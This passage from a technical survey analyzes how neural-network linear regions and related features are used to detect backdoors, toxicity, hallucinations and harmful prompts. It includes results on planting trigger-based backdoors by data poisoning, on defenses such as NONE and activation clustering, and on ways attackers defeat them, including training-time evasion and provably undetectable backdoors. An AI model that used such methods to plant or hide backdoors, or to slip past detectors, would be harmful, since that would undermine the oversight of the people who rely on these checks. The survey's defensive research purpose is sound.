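Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that labels network traffic as benign or malicious. Each input was a flow, which summarizes the packets in one connection using 121 features. The classifier had three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The data contained about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company.

In one experiment, the trigger was a maximum TTL of 66, while normal values ranged from 62 to 64. In another, the trigger also set the minimum TTL to 61. In both experiments, the researchers added the trigger to 1% of the flows and relabeled the malicious half of these as benign. They then clustered the contributions for flows that the network classified as benign.

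With one trigger feature, the suspicious cluster contained 3,233 flows, all with a maximum TTL of 66. Only three triggered flows ended up in the normal cluster. The maximum TTL was also the feature that differed most between the clusters, which pointed to the trigger. With two trigger features, the suspicious cluster contained 3,143 flows, again all triggered, but another 430, or 12% of all triggered flows, ended up in the normal cluster. The clusters were good enough to identify the trigger, but they alone would be an unreliable filter for individual flows.

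About 8% of the flows in the two clusters contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the whole dataset. The experiments therefore don't show that clustering would work if only 1% of the clustered flows contained the trigger.

The table shows the network's accuracy before and after the removal of the weights.

| Trigger | Traffic | Before, clean | Before, with trigger | After, clean | After, with trigger |
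|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Benign | 99.48% | 99.98% | 99.50% | 98.90% |
| One feature | Malicious | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | Benign | 99.57% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 99.96% |
| Two features | Malicious | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

Before the repair, the trigger let nearly all malicious traffic through. Afterward, the network detected triggered malicious traffic about as well as clean malicious traffic, and its accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed. But in the one-feature test, the network misclassified slightly more triggered benign flows as malicious (1.10%, up from 0.02%).

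All the percentages for malicious traffic correspond to whole numbers out of 231, so the test probably included only 231 malicious flows. The difference between 90.91% and 90.48% would then be a single flow. The main effect is far too large to be due to chance, but the test is too small to show a slight drop in attack detection.

### Flat decision regions

In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) give a geometric account of why networks learn backdoors and propose a training method meant to prevent them. A typical trigger replaces some features with fixed values, so all inputs that contain it lie on a flat slice of the input space. If the trigger sets the maximum TTL to 66, the slice is the hyperplane where that feature equals 66. A trigger that fixes k features gives a slice with k fewer dimensions than the input space. Wang and colleagues call these slices hyperplanes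 too.

They prove that such a slice is the only region belonging to the backdoor if the trigger works on every input and no other trigger works. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and applies to any classifier, so it reveals little about ReLU networks specifically. A ReLU network normally can't meet the second condition because its output is continuous. If a TTL of 66 changes the label, a TTL of 66.001 generally will too. Wang and colleagues accept that real backdoors only approximate the ideal case. In small networks with two inputs, they found that the region learned for the backdoor came closer to the ideal slice as the share of poisoned data rose.

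They use piecewise linearity to explain how a network learns the slice. They observed that a trigger pushes the pre-activations of certain units above zero. If these units are on for all triggered inputs, the layer acts on those inputs as one affine map, which makes a flat decision region easy to form. To check this, they planted a backdoor in known units of a ResNet-18. These units were mostly on for triggered inputs, but not for clean inputs or in a network without the backdoor.

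The network is affine around every clean input as well, so linearity alone can't identify a backdoor. The experiment also shows that triggered inputs tend to switch on the same units and drive them to high values.

The training method, called NONE, uses this in four steps, which it repeats during training:

- Train the network and record every unit's pre-activations on the training data.
- Mark a unit as compromised if its pre-activations lie almost entirely on the positive side of the ReLU.
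- For each marked unit, split the recorded values into a low and a high group, and discard training examples in the high group that lie far from the average of the low group.
- Give the marked units new random weights and continue training.

Wang and colleagues tested NONE in 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network. On average, NONE reduced the share of inputs on which the trigger worked from 93.34% without a defense to 1.91%. Activation clustering reduced it only to 45.45%, and the best of the other three defenses to 30.32%. NONE still worked well when between 0.5% and 20% of the data was poisoned.

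NONE also resets some units when there is no attack. On clean data, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average, and by 4.2 to 5.4 points on a set of ten ImageNet classes.

The method fails against large triggers. On CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, attacks succeeded 1% of the time with a 3 by 3 trigger, 32% with a 15 by 15 trigger and almost 100% with a 20 by 20 trigger. The largest trigger covers 39% of the image, so a person would notice it, but there might be no one checking the images in an automated system.

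NONE works almost as well in networks with smooth activation functions, which have no linear pieces. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time with one such function and 2.1% with another, compared with 1.1% for ReLU. Wang and colleagues suspect that trained networks use the nearly linear parts of these functions. Still, the result weakens the claim that piecewise linear functions cause backdoors. NONE may work because triggers produce high values in a few units, an explanation that doesn't involve linear regions.

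The results also assume that the attacker can only poison the data. When Wang and colleagues let an attacker control training and make the hidden values of triggered and clean images similar, 68% to 95% of attacks still succeeded after they applied NONE.

### Backdoors, shortcuts and overfitting

Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from correlated features. A cluster shows only that the network treats a group of inputs differently. For example, if all the malicious traffic in a dataset happened to come from machines with an unusual TTL, the network might learn to rely on the TTL even if nobody had planted a backdoor.

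Such accidental shortcuts are common enough that researchers use similar tools to look for them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) clusters inputs by how much each pixel contributed to the model's decision. In one test, 20% of the digits in a class had a color that the others lacked, and the method looked for the cluster those digits would form.

A shortcut can be as dangerous as a planted backdoor, because some patterns in clean data are so closely tied to one class that an attacker can use them as triggers. Wang and colleagues call these patterns "natural" backdoors. The triggers worked on an average of 71% of inputs without a defense and 41% with the NONE defense.

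Someone therefore has to judge what a cluster means. In the intrusion tests, the suspicious feature was the TTL, and an expert would know that it shouldn't decide whether traffic is benign. The contribution of a single pixel is much harder to interpret. The paper describes an extension to convolutional networks as feasible but doesn't test one.

The method also needs data that contain the trigger, although they don't have to be labeled. The detector that votes on selected bits to find adversarial images likewise needs examples of the attack. A company that downloads a finished model without its training data usually has no data with the trigger. Unlike many other defenses, the method doesn't need a set of trusted clean data.

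The evidence so far comes from one simulated dataset, with backdoors that Høyheim and colleagues planted themselves. They did not compare the method with activation clustering or any other defense on the same data. The trigger features stood out less when there were two, which suggests an attacker could hide a trigger by spreading it over many features.

Even improved versions of these methods could not guarantee that a model has no backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain models can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. These models include ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random units.

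## Why the exact picture fails for transformers

The exact regions and affine maps in the previous sections exist only if every part of a network is piecewise affine. Transformers contain several parts that are not, and any one of them can make the output non-affine within what would otherwise be a region.

### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector. Each block updates these vectors in two steps. An attention layer adds information from other tokens, and a feedforward layer then processes each vector separately. Most models also normalize the vectors before each step. After the last block, an unembedding layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

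| Part | Piecewise affine? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers and additions | yes | they are affine |
| Feedforward block with ReLU | yes | it is an ordinary ReLU network |
| Feedforward block with GELU or SiLU | no | the slope changes gradually |
| Gated feedforward block | no, even with ReLU | it multiplies two functions of the input |
| Attention | no | its weights depend on the input through products and exponentials |
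| Normalization | no | it divides by a measure of the vector's length |

Attention computes a query q for the current token, and a key k_j and a value v_j for each token j it can draw on. All of these are linear functions of the token vectors. The output is a weighted sum of the values. To get the weights, attention divides the scores q · k_j by a temperature τ, usually the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax, as a classifier does to its logits. This makes the output a non-affine function of the scores. Suppose there are two tokens with values 1 and 0, τ is 1, and the second score is always 0. As the first score rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.73 to 0.88, whereas an affine function would rise by the same amount each time. The scores are not affine functions of the input either, because q and k_j both depend on the input and are multiplied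 together.

A common normalization, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. It maps (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13) and (4, 3) to (1.13, 0.85). An affine function would map the midpoint (3.5, 3.5) to the average of these outputs, (0.99, 0.99), but RMSNorm maps it to (1, 1).

SiLU multiplies the pre-activation z by 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both resemble ReLU far from zero, but neither has a border where one affine map replaces another.

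Many recent models use gated units, which compute SiLU(w · x) × (v · x). Replacing SiLU with ReLU does not make these units piecewise affine, because the output is still the product (w · x)(v · x) wherever w · x is positive. For example, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the ReLU version outputs 0 at (0, 0), 6 at (2, 3) and 24 at (4, 6). These points are evenly spaced on a line, so an affine function that matched the first two outputs would give 12 at the third. The unit is therefore not affine along this line, even though the gate is on at both (2, 3) and (4, 6).

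In a transformer, two inputs whose pre-activations have the same signs can have different gradients, so the pattern of signs no longer determines the local linear map. Software can still record which pre-activations are positive, and backpropagation still gives the gradient at any input.

### Analyzing one block or fixing some factors

One way to recover exact regions is to study a single feedforward block with ReLU units, which divides the space of its input vectors into convex polytopes. However, these regions contain hidden vectors rather than texts. The same word can fall into different regions in different sentences because attention has already mixed in information from other tokens. A vector may also be close to a border even though no text could produce the small change needed to reach it.

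Another way is to record the attention weights and normalization divisors for one input, then treat them as constants. Attention becomes a fixed weighted sum and normalization becomes division by a fixed number, so both are linear. A transformer with ReLU units is then piecewise affine, and the affine map at that input gives the correct output for it.

In the gated unit, the gate w · x equals 2 at (2, 3). Holding it at 2 turns the unit into 2·x2, which correctly gives 6 at this point but gives 12 instead of 24 at (4, 6). The slopes of the fixed version are 0 and 2, while the true gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). An analyst using the fixed version to look for a backdoor would wrongly conclude that x1 has no influence on the output.

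Each input also produces its own fixed version of the network. The regions around two inputs then belong to different partitions, so no single set of borders applies along the whole path between them.

### Region membership as a probability

*From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) extends the theory of max-affine splines to smooth activation functions by replacing membership in a region with a probability.

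A ReLU unit outputs the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z. The soft version gives each function a weight proportional to its exponential, so the weight of z is exp(z)/(1 + exp(z)). The output is z times this weight, which is SiLU. The weight can be read as the probability that the unit is "on", which is 52% at z = 0.1, 88% at z = 2 and 99.8% at z = 6. An activation pattern records a 1 in all three cases, while the probability keeps some information about how close the input is to the border.

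A parameter β between 0 and 1 controls how sharp the choice is by multiplying z inside the exponentials by β/(1 − β). At β = 1/2 the unit is SiLU, and as β approaches 1 it approaches ReLU. At β = 0 both functions get equal weight, so the unit computes the single affine function z/2.

The probabilities come from a model in which each input is a noisy copy of one of the slope vectors. They don't measure how often training inputs fell on each side of the border. Every pattern has some probability at every input, so there are no definite regions. Multiplying the probabilities of the units gives the probability of a whole pattern only under extra conditions. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that perpendicular weight vectors for different units are sufficient, but ordinary training does not ensure this.

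Averaging the affine functions with these weights reproduces the output but not the gradient. A change in z also changes the weights, so at z = 2 the averaged slope is 0.88, while the slope of SiLU is 1.09. The paper's experiments measured classification accuracy, so they don't show whether soft patterns reveal anomalies well.

### The limit in which softmax becomes a maximum

Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the attention weights on the highest score. In the limit, the key with the highest score gets all the weight. Su and Liu (2026), in *Expressivity of Transformers*, study this limit with tropical geometry. It uses an arithmetic in which taking the maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. The link to softmax is the expression

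τ · log(exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ)),

which tends to max(a, b) as τ shrinks. For a = 3 and b = 1, it is 3.13 at τ = 1 and 3.0000000002 at τ = 0.1.

Su and Liu prove that, for a fixed set of keys, the limiting model divides the space of queries into a power diagram. The winning key maximizes q · k_j, so the keys are the centers and their squared lengths are the weights, by the same algebra as for a ReLU layer. Because of these weights, the winning key may not be the one nearest the query. For example, with keys (1, 0) and (3, 0), the query (1, 0) equals the first key, but the second key wins because its score is 3 and the first key's is 1. Within each cell, the output is constant and equals the winning token's value.

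The cells also exist in a trained softmax model, as the sets of queries that give a particular key the largest weight, but the output varies within each cell because the other tokens keep some weight. Multiplying a query by a positive number never changes which key gets the largest weight, so we can't detect an unusually large query from its cell. The cells are fixed only while the keys are fixed. When the whole text varies, the queries and keys change together, and the borders between cells are generally curved.

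To connect the limit with real models, Su and Liu bound the error by a multiple of exp(−δ/τ), where δ is the winner's lead over every other score. In their example, there are 512 tokens, the keys have length 64 and the lead is 2. With τ = 0.125, the winner gets over 99.99% of the weight. But standard attention divides the scores by √64, so τ should be 8. If the winner leads each of the other 511 keys by exactly 2, its weight is then

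1 / (1 + 511 × exp(−0.25)),

or about 0.25%. To get 99%, it would need a lead of about 87. The bound itself is valid, but the example does not show that ordinary attention is close to the limit.

### Counting the regions of the limiting model

For N tokens, one attention head divides the queries into at most N cells. Most models run several heads in parallel, and H heads can produce up to about N^H combinations of cells if H is at most the length d of the token vectors. For 512 tokens and eight heads, that is 512^8, or about 4.7 × 10^21.

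Su and Liu prove that, for L layers with as many heads as dimensions, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to N^(dL). They count regions for one token's vector while the keys stay fixed, and they leave out normalization. The proof relies on specially chosen weights. For example, the query (x, 1) and the keys (j, −j²/2), where j is a whole number, give the scores jx − j²/2, and the score is highest for the j closest to x. Such a head cuts a line into N intervals. One head per coordinate makes N^d boxes, and the feedforward block folds the space so that the next layer can divide it again.

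Like ReLU networks, transformers with random weights have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. Su and Liu sampled two million points in two dimensions for models with two to five tokens. The number of regions they found in one-layer models grew roughly as N^0.13, while the maximum grows as N².

### What some transformer could represent

Two other results describe what transformers can do with suitable weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) shows that three transformer layers can reproduce one layer of a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several affine functions. The first steps compute the affine functions and gather them from all the tokens, and another attention layer selects the largest.

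If attention uses a true maximum, the match is exact. With softmax, multiplying the scores by a large enough number λ makes the match as close as desired. For example, if 3 and 1 are both the scores and the values, the weighted average is 2.76 at λ = 1 and 2.9999 at λ = 5.

This gives a lower bound on the number of regions that grows exponentially with depth. For four tokens with one number each, the bound is 67 regions for three layers, 3,283 for six and 160,867 for nine. However, these are regions of the maxout networks. Gu and colleagues state that transformers are not piecewise linear, and they count an architecture as having a given number of regions if it can approximate a function with that many.

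*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a single attention head with a linear layer before it. For any set of affine functions a_i · x + b_i, the linear layer can place the slopes and offsets in the keys and x in the query, so that the attention scores are the values of these functions. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the largest score, and the value matrix can assign any chosen output to each cell, the region where one of the functions is largest. The approximation can be as accurate as desired except in a thin zone around the borders between cells.

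Neither paper shows that training leads to such weights, so a detector can't rely on an attention head in a trained model dividing its inputs this way.

### Exact cells at the output

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) begins with the unembedding layer of trained language models, where the geometry is exact. This layer gives token j the logit W_j · h + b_j, where h is the final hidden vector. The hidden vectors for which token j has the highest logit therefore form a cell of a power diagram (also called a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram), with center W_j/2 and weight b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4. This holds whatever activation functions the earlier layers use.

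Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells. They also present a theorem that one cell contains another whenever the difference between their weights exceeds the squared distance between their centers. This would explain how a model represents "dog" as a kind of animal.

The theorem is false because the cells of a partition do not overlap. In the three-unit network, region 111 has center (2, 2) and weight 6, and region 110 has center (1, 1) and weight 2. The weights differ by 4, which is more than the squared distance of 2 between the centers, but region 110 does not lie inside region 111. The condition implies only that a center lies outside its own cell.

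The same comparison may still be useful as a statistic. In tests on Phi-2, a small language model, it recognized members of four categories with 59% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 51% for a random baseline. In another model, Gemma-2-2B, it recognized animals with 57% accuracy, compared with 58% for the baseline.

### From one token to several

Ma and Wolfinger prove that a transformer is piecewise affine if it receives a single token. With only one key, the attention weight is always 1, so attention reduces to multiplication by fixed matrices. If the feedforward blocks use ReLU, every step is affine or piecewise affine, so the whole model is piecewise affine.

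The theorem leaves out normalization. Ma and Wolfinger argue in a remark that RMSNorm, though not affine, preserves the assignment of vectors to regions because it only changes their length. This is not true of later layers in general. For example, if a unit with weights (1, 0, 0) and bias −1 reads a normalized vector of three numbers, its border is curved. It is the part of the cone 2·x1² = x2² + x3² where x1 is positive. Without normalization, the border would be the plane x1 = 1.

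For smooth activation functions, one proposal is to replace each one with a small ReLU network that approximates it closely on a given dataset. This replacement isn't unique, because a curve can be approximated with ten straight pieces or a thousand. Each choice gives different regions and patterns, so the regions depend on the analyst as well as on the model.

With several tokens, the whole model no longer has a fixed set of regions. Ma and Wolfinger describe each attention layer as the single-token calculation plus a displacement caused by the other tokens. The single-token network and its regions stay the same for every text. But the displacement depends on the whole text through the softmax weights, and it can move the hidden vector into a different region at each layer. The region at one layer therefore doesn't determine the final output.

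### Reading out a hidden vector

Ma and Wolfinger use the single-token network to interpret hidden vectors, a method they call the Geometric Lens. The method runs a token's hidden vector from some layer through the remaining layers with attention to other tokens switched off, then reads out the token with the highest logit. It requires no training.

The other two readouts in the comparison were the logit lens, which applies the unembedding layer directly to the hidden vector, and Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a separate prompt and lets a model continue the text. The test prompts contained misleading information. In one, a statement that Marseille and Lyon had swapped names came before a question about which city the Louvre is in. The models usually answered Marseille or Lyon instead of Paris.

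The table shows how often the correct city was the top token, averaged over 100 prompts each for Paris, London and Berlin. All three readouts used layer 20.

| Method | Phi-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Logit lens | 6.7% | 25.0% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Patchscopes | 31.0% | 25.0% | 24.3% | 2.3% |
| Geometric Lens | 45.3% | 48.3% | 32.3% | 25.7% |

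The Geometric Lens did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and city, and tied with Patchscopes in the other. So the correct answer could often be recovered from the middle of the model even when the model answered incorrectly. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 after seeing correct tokens appear around that depth, and used it for all four models even though the models differ in depth.

The results don't test whether the models have linear regions, because the readout runs the actual model, including its normalization and its smooth or gated units, and doesn't depend on the geometric description.

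Disagreement between the readout and the final answer is also not in itself a sign of error. On ordinary prompts about the capitals of 249 countries, Phi-2's readout matched the final token only in the last several layers. A detector that flagged every disagreement at layer 20 would probably flag many correct answers.

### Counting sign changes in trained models

Researchers can also apply measures from ReLU networks to transformers that lack exact linear regions. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies the local density estimate of Humayun and colleagues to language models. The estimate counts the pre-activations that change sign among 24 points close to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

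Massive activations are a few hidden values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In a ReLU layer, the distance from a vector x to a unit's border is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, which is large if one entry of x is huge and its weight is not too small. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a small neighborhood around x contains no borders if one entry is large enough and every unit gives that entry enough weight.

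Experiments tested the idea by setting the largest hidden values to zero in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare and in Pythia 160M, which was trained on a large collection of text. The experiments also attacked the models by slightly changing the token vectors.

| Model | Values set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.65 |
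| Small GPT | four largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.09 |
| Small GPT | four random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | six largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | six random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest values increased the number of sign changes and made the predictions less stable. It also greatly reduced accuracy, so part of the effect may come from general damage to the model. Removing random values is a weak control, because most hidden values are small and removing them changes the vector much less than removing the largest ones.

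Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only ReLU networks without attention or normalization. Normalization is another possible explanation. It gives every vector about the same length, so increasing one entry can't move a vector arbitrarily far from the borders between linear regions. But when one entry is very large, normalization shrinks all the others, so small changes to the input have less effect on the signs.

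The count can help detect anomalies only if it differs between ordinary and unusual texts, and the experiments did not compare the two. Massive activations in language models typically vary little between inputs. If they largely determine the count, the count may depend more on the model than on the text.

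## Region features as detectors in language models

A language model has no exact linear regions, but software can still record the signs of its pre-activations. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation*, used these signs to recognize toxic text, such as insults and threats. They reported far higher scores than existing toxicity detectors, but the comparison was uneven and the dataset partly revealed the correct labels.

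### Seven features per layer

The method reads the gates in each feedforward block of Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B. For a token with vector x, a gate with weights w has the pre-activation w · x and counts as on if this is positive. The distance from x to the gate's border is |w · x| / ‖w‖, the same formula as for a ReLU unit in the first layer. The method computes the share of gates that are on and the distance to the nearest border for each token, then summarizes both over the whole text:

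- the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the share
- the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the distance.

Suppose a block has three gates with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a text has three tokens.

| Token vector | Pre-activations | Share of gates on | Distance to nearest border |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 7 | 100% | 3 |
| (−1, 2) | −1, 2, 1 | 67% | 0.71 |
| (2, −4) | 2, −4, −2 | 33% | 1.41 |

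The four share features are 67%, 33%, 100% and 33%, and the three distance features are 0.71, 1.71 and 1.17. With seven features per layer, a 32-layer model yields 224 numbers for a text of any length.

These features contain much less information than an activation pattern because they don't record which gates are on. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* proves that flipping one unit in a ReLU network changes the affine map's matrix by a rank-one matrix. Two patterns with the same share of gates on but many differing bits can therefore have very different affine maps.

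The gates have no biases, so all their borders pass through the origin, and lengthening a token's vector doesn't change its pattern. The vectors entering the block are also normalized to roughly equal length, so the distance from a vector to a border mostly reflects the angle between them. With smooth gated units, the borders only mark where a gate's sign changes, although Balestriero and colleagues call their description of the regions exact.

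### The toxicity results

Balestriero and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of texts labeled toxic or clean. This is supervised classification, not anomaly detection, because the classifiers learn from examples of the toxic text they have to detect. The table shows the results on a dataset they assembled from several sources. A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees.

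| Detector | AUROC | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing detector | 82.08% | 0.008 s |
| Llama2-7B, all layers, linear classifier | 99.18% | 0.061 s |
| Llama2-7B, first three layers, random forest | 94.68% | 0.005 s |
| Mistral-7B, all layers, linear classifier | 98.45% | 0.066 s |
| Mistral-7B, first three layers, random forest | 93.73% | 0.006 s |

The three-layer versions are fast because they don't need to run the rest of the model.

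On Jigsaw, a public competition to identify six kinds of toxicity in Wikipedia comments, boosted decision trees using the Llama2-7B features reached an average AUROC of 99.88%, compared with 98.85% for the top leaderboard entry. Features from the much larger Llama2-70B did no better, at 99.86%.

Performance was much worse with fewer labels. In a separate test on Jigsaw comments, a linear classifier averaged 86.30% with a tenth of the training labels and 77.62% with a fiftieth. For threats, it scored 75.81% and 65.53%.

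The six rival detectors were small, ready-made models with AUROCs between 65.20% and 82.08%. At least three had been trained on Jigsaw comments, so their training data overlapped with the new dataset. But Balestriero and colleagues did not retrain them on that dataset, whereas they trained their own classifiers on part of it. Models made for short comments also had to detect a single toxic sentence inside a patent or a code file. The 17-point gap therefore reflects differences in training as well as in features.

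### How the dataset gives the label away

The clean texts were 15,000 questions from the Dolly dataset and 20,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, patents and legal texts. The toxic texts were toxic Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset and copies of the Pile documents with one toxic sentence inserted at a random place. The paper's main text also lists clean Jigsaw comments, but according to an appendix, the results above exclude them. The test therefore included only toxic Wikipedia comments and only clean Dolly questions.

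A detector could score well on this dataset just by recognizing the source. Suppose half of the toxic texts are Wikipedia comments and the other half are Pile documents with a toxic sentence. If a detector gives Wikipedia comments the highest score, Dolly questions the lowest and all Pile documents the same score in between, a toxic comment outscores every clean text. A toxic Pile document outscores the Dolly questions, which are 43% of the clean texts, and ties with the other 57%, so it outscores 71% of clean texts if ties count as half. The average over the two kinds of toxic text is 86%, higher than any rival detector's result.

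In another experiment, Balestriero and colleagues used the seven features to identify which of seven sources a text came from. The linear classifier on Llama2-7B features had an AUROC of at least 99.33% for every source, and the first few layers were enough for nearly perfect results. Text length may contribute to these results, since a longer text has more tokens and so tends to have a lower minimum and a higher maximum. Vocabulary may also contribute, because in early layers a token's vector still depends largely on the token itself.

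The classifier could not have separated the altered Pile documents from the originals by recognizing their source. But it may have detected that the inserted sentences were out of place rather than toxic, since a sentence about an ethnic group is out of place in the middle of a code file even if it is harmless. The paper has no control that inserts harmless sentences into other documents, which would have shown whether the features detect toxicity or out-of-place text.

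When Balestriero and colleagues added the clean Jigsaw comments, the AUROC fell from 99.18% to 89.80% for Llama2-7B and from 98.45% to 88.14% for Mistral-7B. They attribute the drop to wrong labels in Jigsaw, where they found plainly abusive comments labeled "clean". Wrong labels may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because the AUROC on Jigsaw itself was 99.88% with labels from the same source.

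Even the classifiers with lower AUROC figures could be useful in practice, depending on the kinds of errors they make. Most prompts to a deployed model are harmless, so a detector needs a very low false positive rate, as *Toxicity Detection for Free* points out. The classifiers' AUROC figures don't show how many toxic texts they would catch at such a rate.

The paper also doesn't compare its method with a linear classifier trained on the hidden values of the same layers, so it doesn't show that signs and distances add anything to ordinary activations. *Redefining Experts* found that features aggregated over a whole layer are more robust indicators of toxicity than single neurons, in tests on the Jigsaw and ToxiCN datasets. This supports summarizing a layer, but not using region geometry to do it.

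### Expert routing as a pattern

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model has many feedforward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router gives each expert e the score w_e · h, where h is the token's hidden vector, and selects the k experts with the highest scores.

The router's choice of experts creates exact regions even when the experts use smooth activation functions. Experts i and j swap ranks at the hyperplane (w_i − w_j) · h = 0. The vectors sent to a given set of experts are those for which every selected expert outscores every unselected one, so they form a convex polytope. The layer's output is not affine within the polytope, but the set of selected experts identifies the region exactly, as an activation pattern does. OLMoE, a small open model, selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer, which allows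 about 4.4 billion sets per layer. Detectors therefore usually count how often the router selects each expert instead of comparing whole sets.

Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, tested whether these counts can be used to identify the type of task. Each prompt's signature lists every expert's share of the selections in its layer, which gives 1,024 numbers across OLMoE's 16 layers. The test used 20 prompts in each of four categories: code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. The average similarity between signatures was 0.84 within a category and 0.62 across categories. A linear classifier identified the correct category for 74 of the 80 prompts (92.5%), compared with 25% expected from guessing.

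Random routing that used the experts equally often could not explain the difference, but Avinash did not compare the signatures with any other baseline, such as hidden values or word counts. Code and stories use such different words that almost any summary of the text might distinguish them. The experiment also included no anomalous prompts.

Routing seems to reveal less about whether a prompt is harmful. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found only a modest difference in routing between benign and harmful prompts in Mixtral 8x7B. Most experts processed both kinds of prompt, and a limited subset clearly favored one.

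*Variational Routing* (2026) comes closer to anomaly detection. Its normal inputs are elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, its near-OOD inputs are other science questions from ARC, and its far-OOD inputs are medical and legal questions. The baseline is router entropy, which is high when the router spreads its probabilities evenly over the experts. The proposed method makes the router probabilistic and uses measures such as how much the router's scores vary between random samples. The paper reports that this detects OOD inputs better than router entropy does on Granite-MoE. However, the method measures the router's uncertainty, not whether the set of selected experts is unusual.

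### Routing and hallucinations

The most detailed comparison concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built a detector called InnerExpert that combines routing features with ordinary ones. The routing features include each expert's share of use, how evenly the model uses its experts, and how similar the selected experts' outputs are. The ordinary features summarize hidden vectors and attention weights. For OLMoE, the two sets total 1,360 numbers per token.

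InnerExpert is a supervised classifier trained on answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025. Another language model marked the false passages in these answers by comparing the answers with reference texts. The test data are news questions from the first half of 2026 and samples from four other question sets. An answer's score is the highest score among its tokens.

The table shows the average AUROC over the five test sets. HaluNet is a neural network trained on hidden values and token probabilities. Semantic Energy compares several sampled answers. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own answer a low probability.

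| Detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert, best classifier | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| HaluNet | 85.1% | 90.1% |
| Semantic Energy | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Summary of hidden vectors alone | 81.7% | 72.2% |
| Entropy of expert use alone | 61.3% | 88.4% |
| Router entropy alone | 56.5% | 32.7% |
| Perplexity | 17.2% | 60.8% |

No single routing feature works well for both models. The entropy of expert use performs almost as well as HaluNet on Gemma 4 but is weak on OLMoE, where the summary of hidden vectors is much better. On Gemma 4, router entropy tends to be lower for false answers, although we would expect it to be higher if it measured a lack of knowledge.

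An AUROC far below 50% is also informative because the score can be reversed. On OLMoE, reversing perplexity would raise its AUROC from 17.2% to 82.8%, above the 69.3% of the best individual routing feature. One possible explanation is that false and correct answers differ in length. Several routing features also depend on length because they accumulate over the answer, and the comparison includes no detector that uses length alone.

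HaluNet is the closest thing to a comparison with ordinary activations. InnerExpert scored 3.1 points higher than HaluNet on OLMoE and 1.1 points higher on Gemma 4. Fonseca and colleagues had to rebuild HaluNet from its published description, and they tried five types of classifier for InnerExpert. Four of the five scored below HaluNet on Gemma 4, and scores for all five on OLMoE ranged from 61.0% to 88.2%.

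InnerExpert has a clearer advantage in locating the false words within an answer, which HaluNet can't do. Its best token-level AUROC was 76.2% on OLMoE and 75.3% on Gemma 4, compared with 63.9% and 55.1% for the best single ordinary signal. But the ordinary signals were not combined in a trained classifier, so part of the gain may come from training. Fonseca and colleagues don't report results for InnerExpert with only its ordinary features, which would show how much routing adds. The full detector makes answers take about three times as long to generate.

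### Harmful prompts and ordinary activations

Most recent detectors of harmful prompts use the values of hidden activations, not their signs or regions. Some are very simple, such as the one in *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026), which measures how far a prompt's hidden vector points in a single direction associated with refusing requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it distinguished malicious from benign prompts with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of malicious prompts that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

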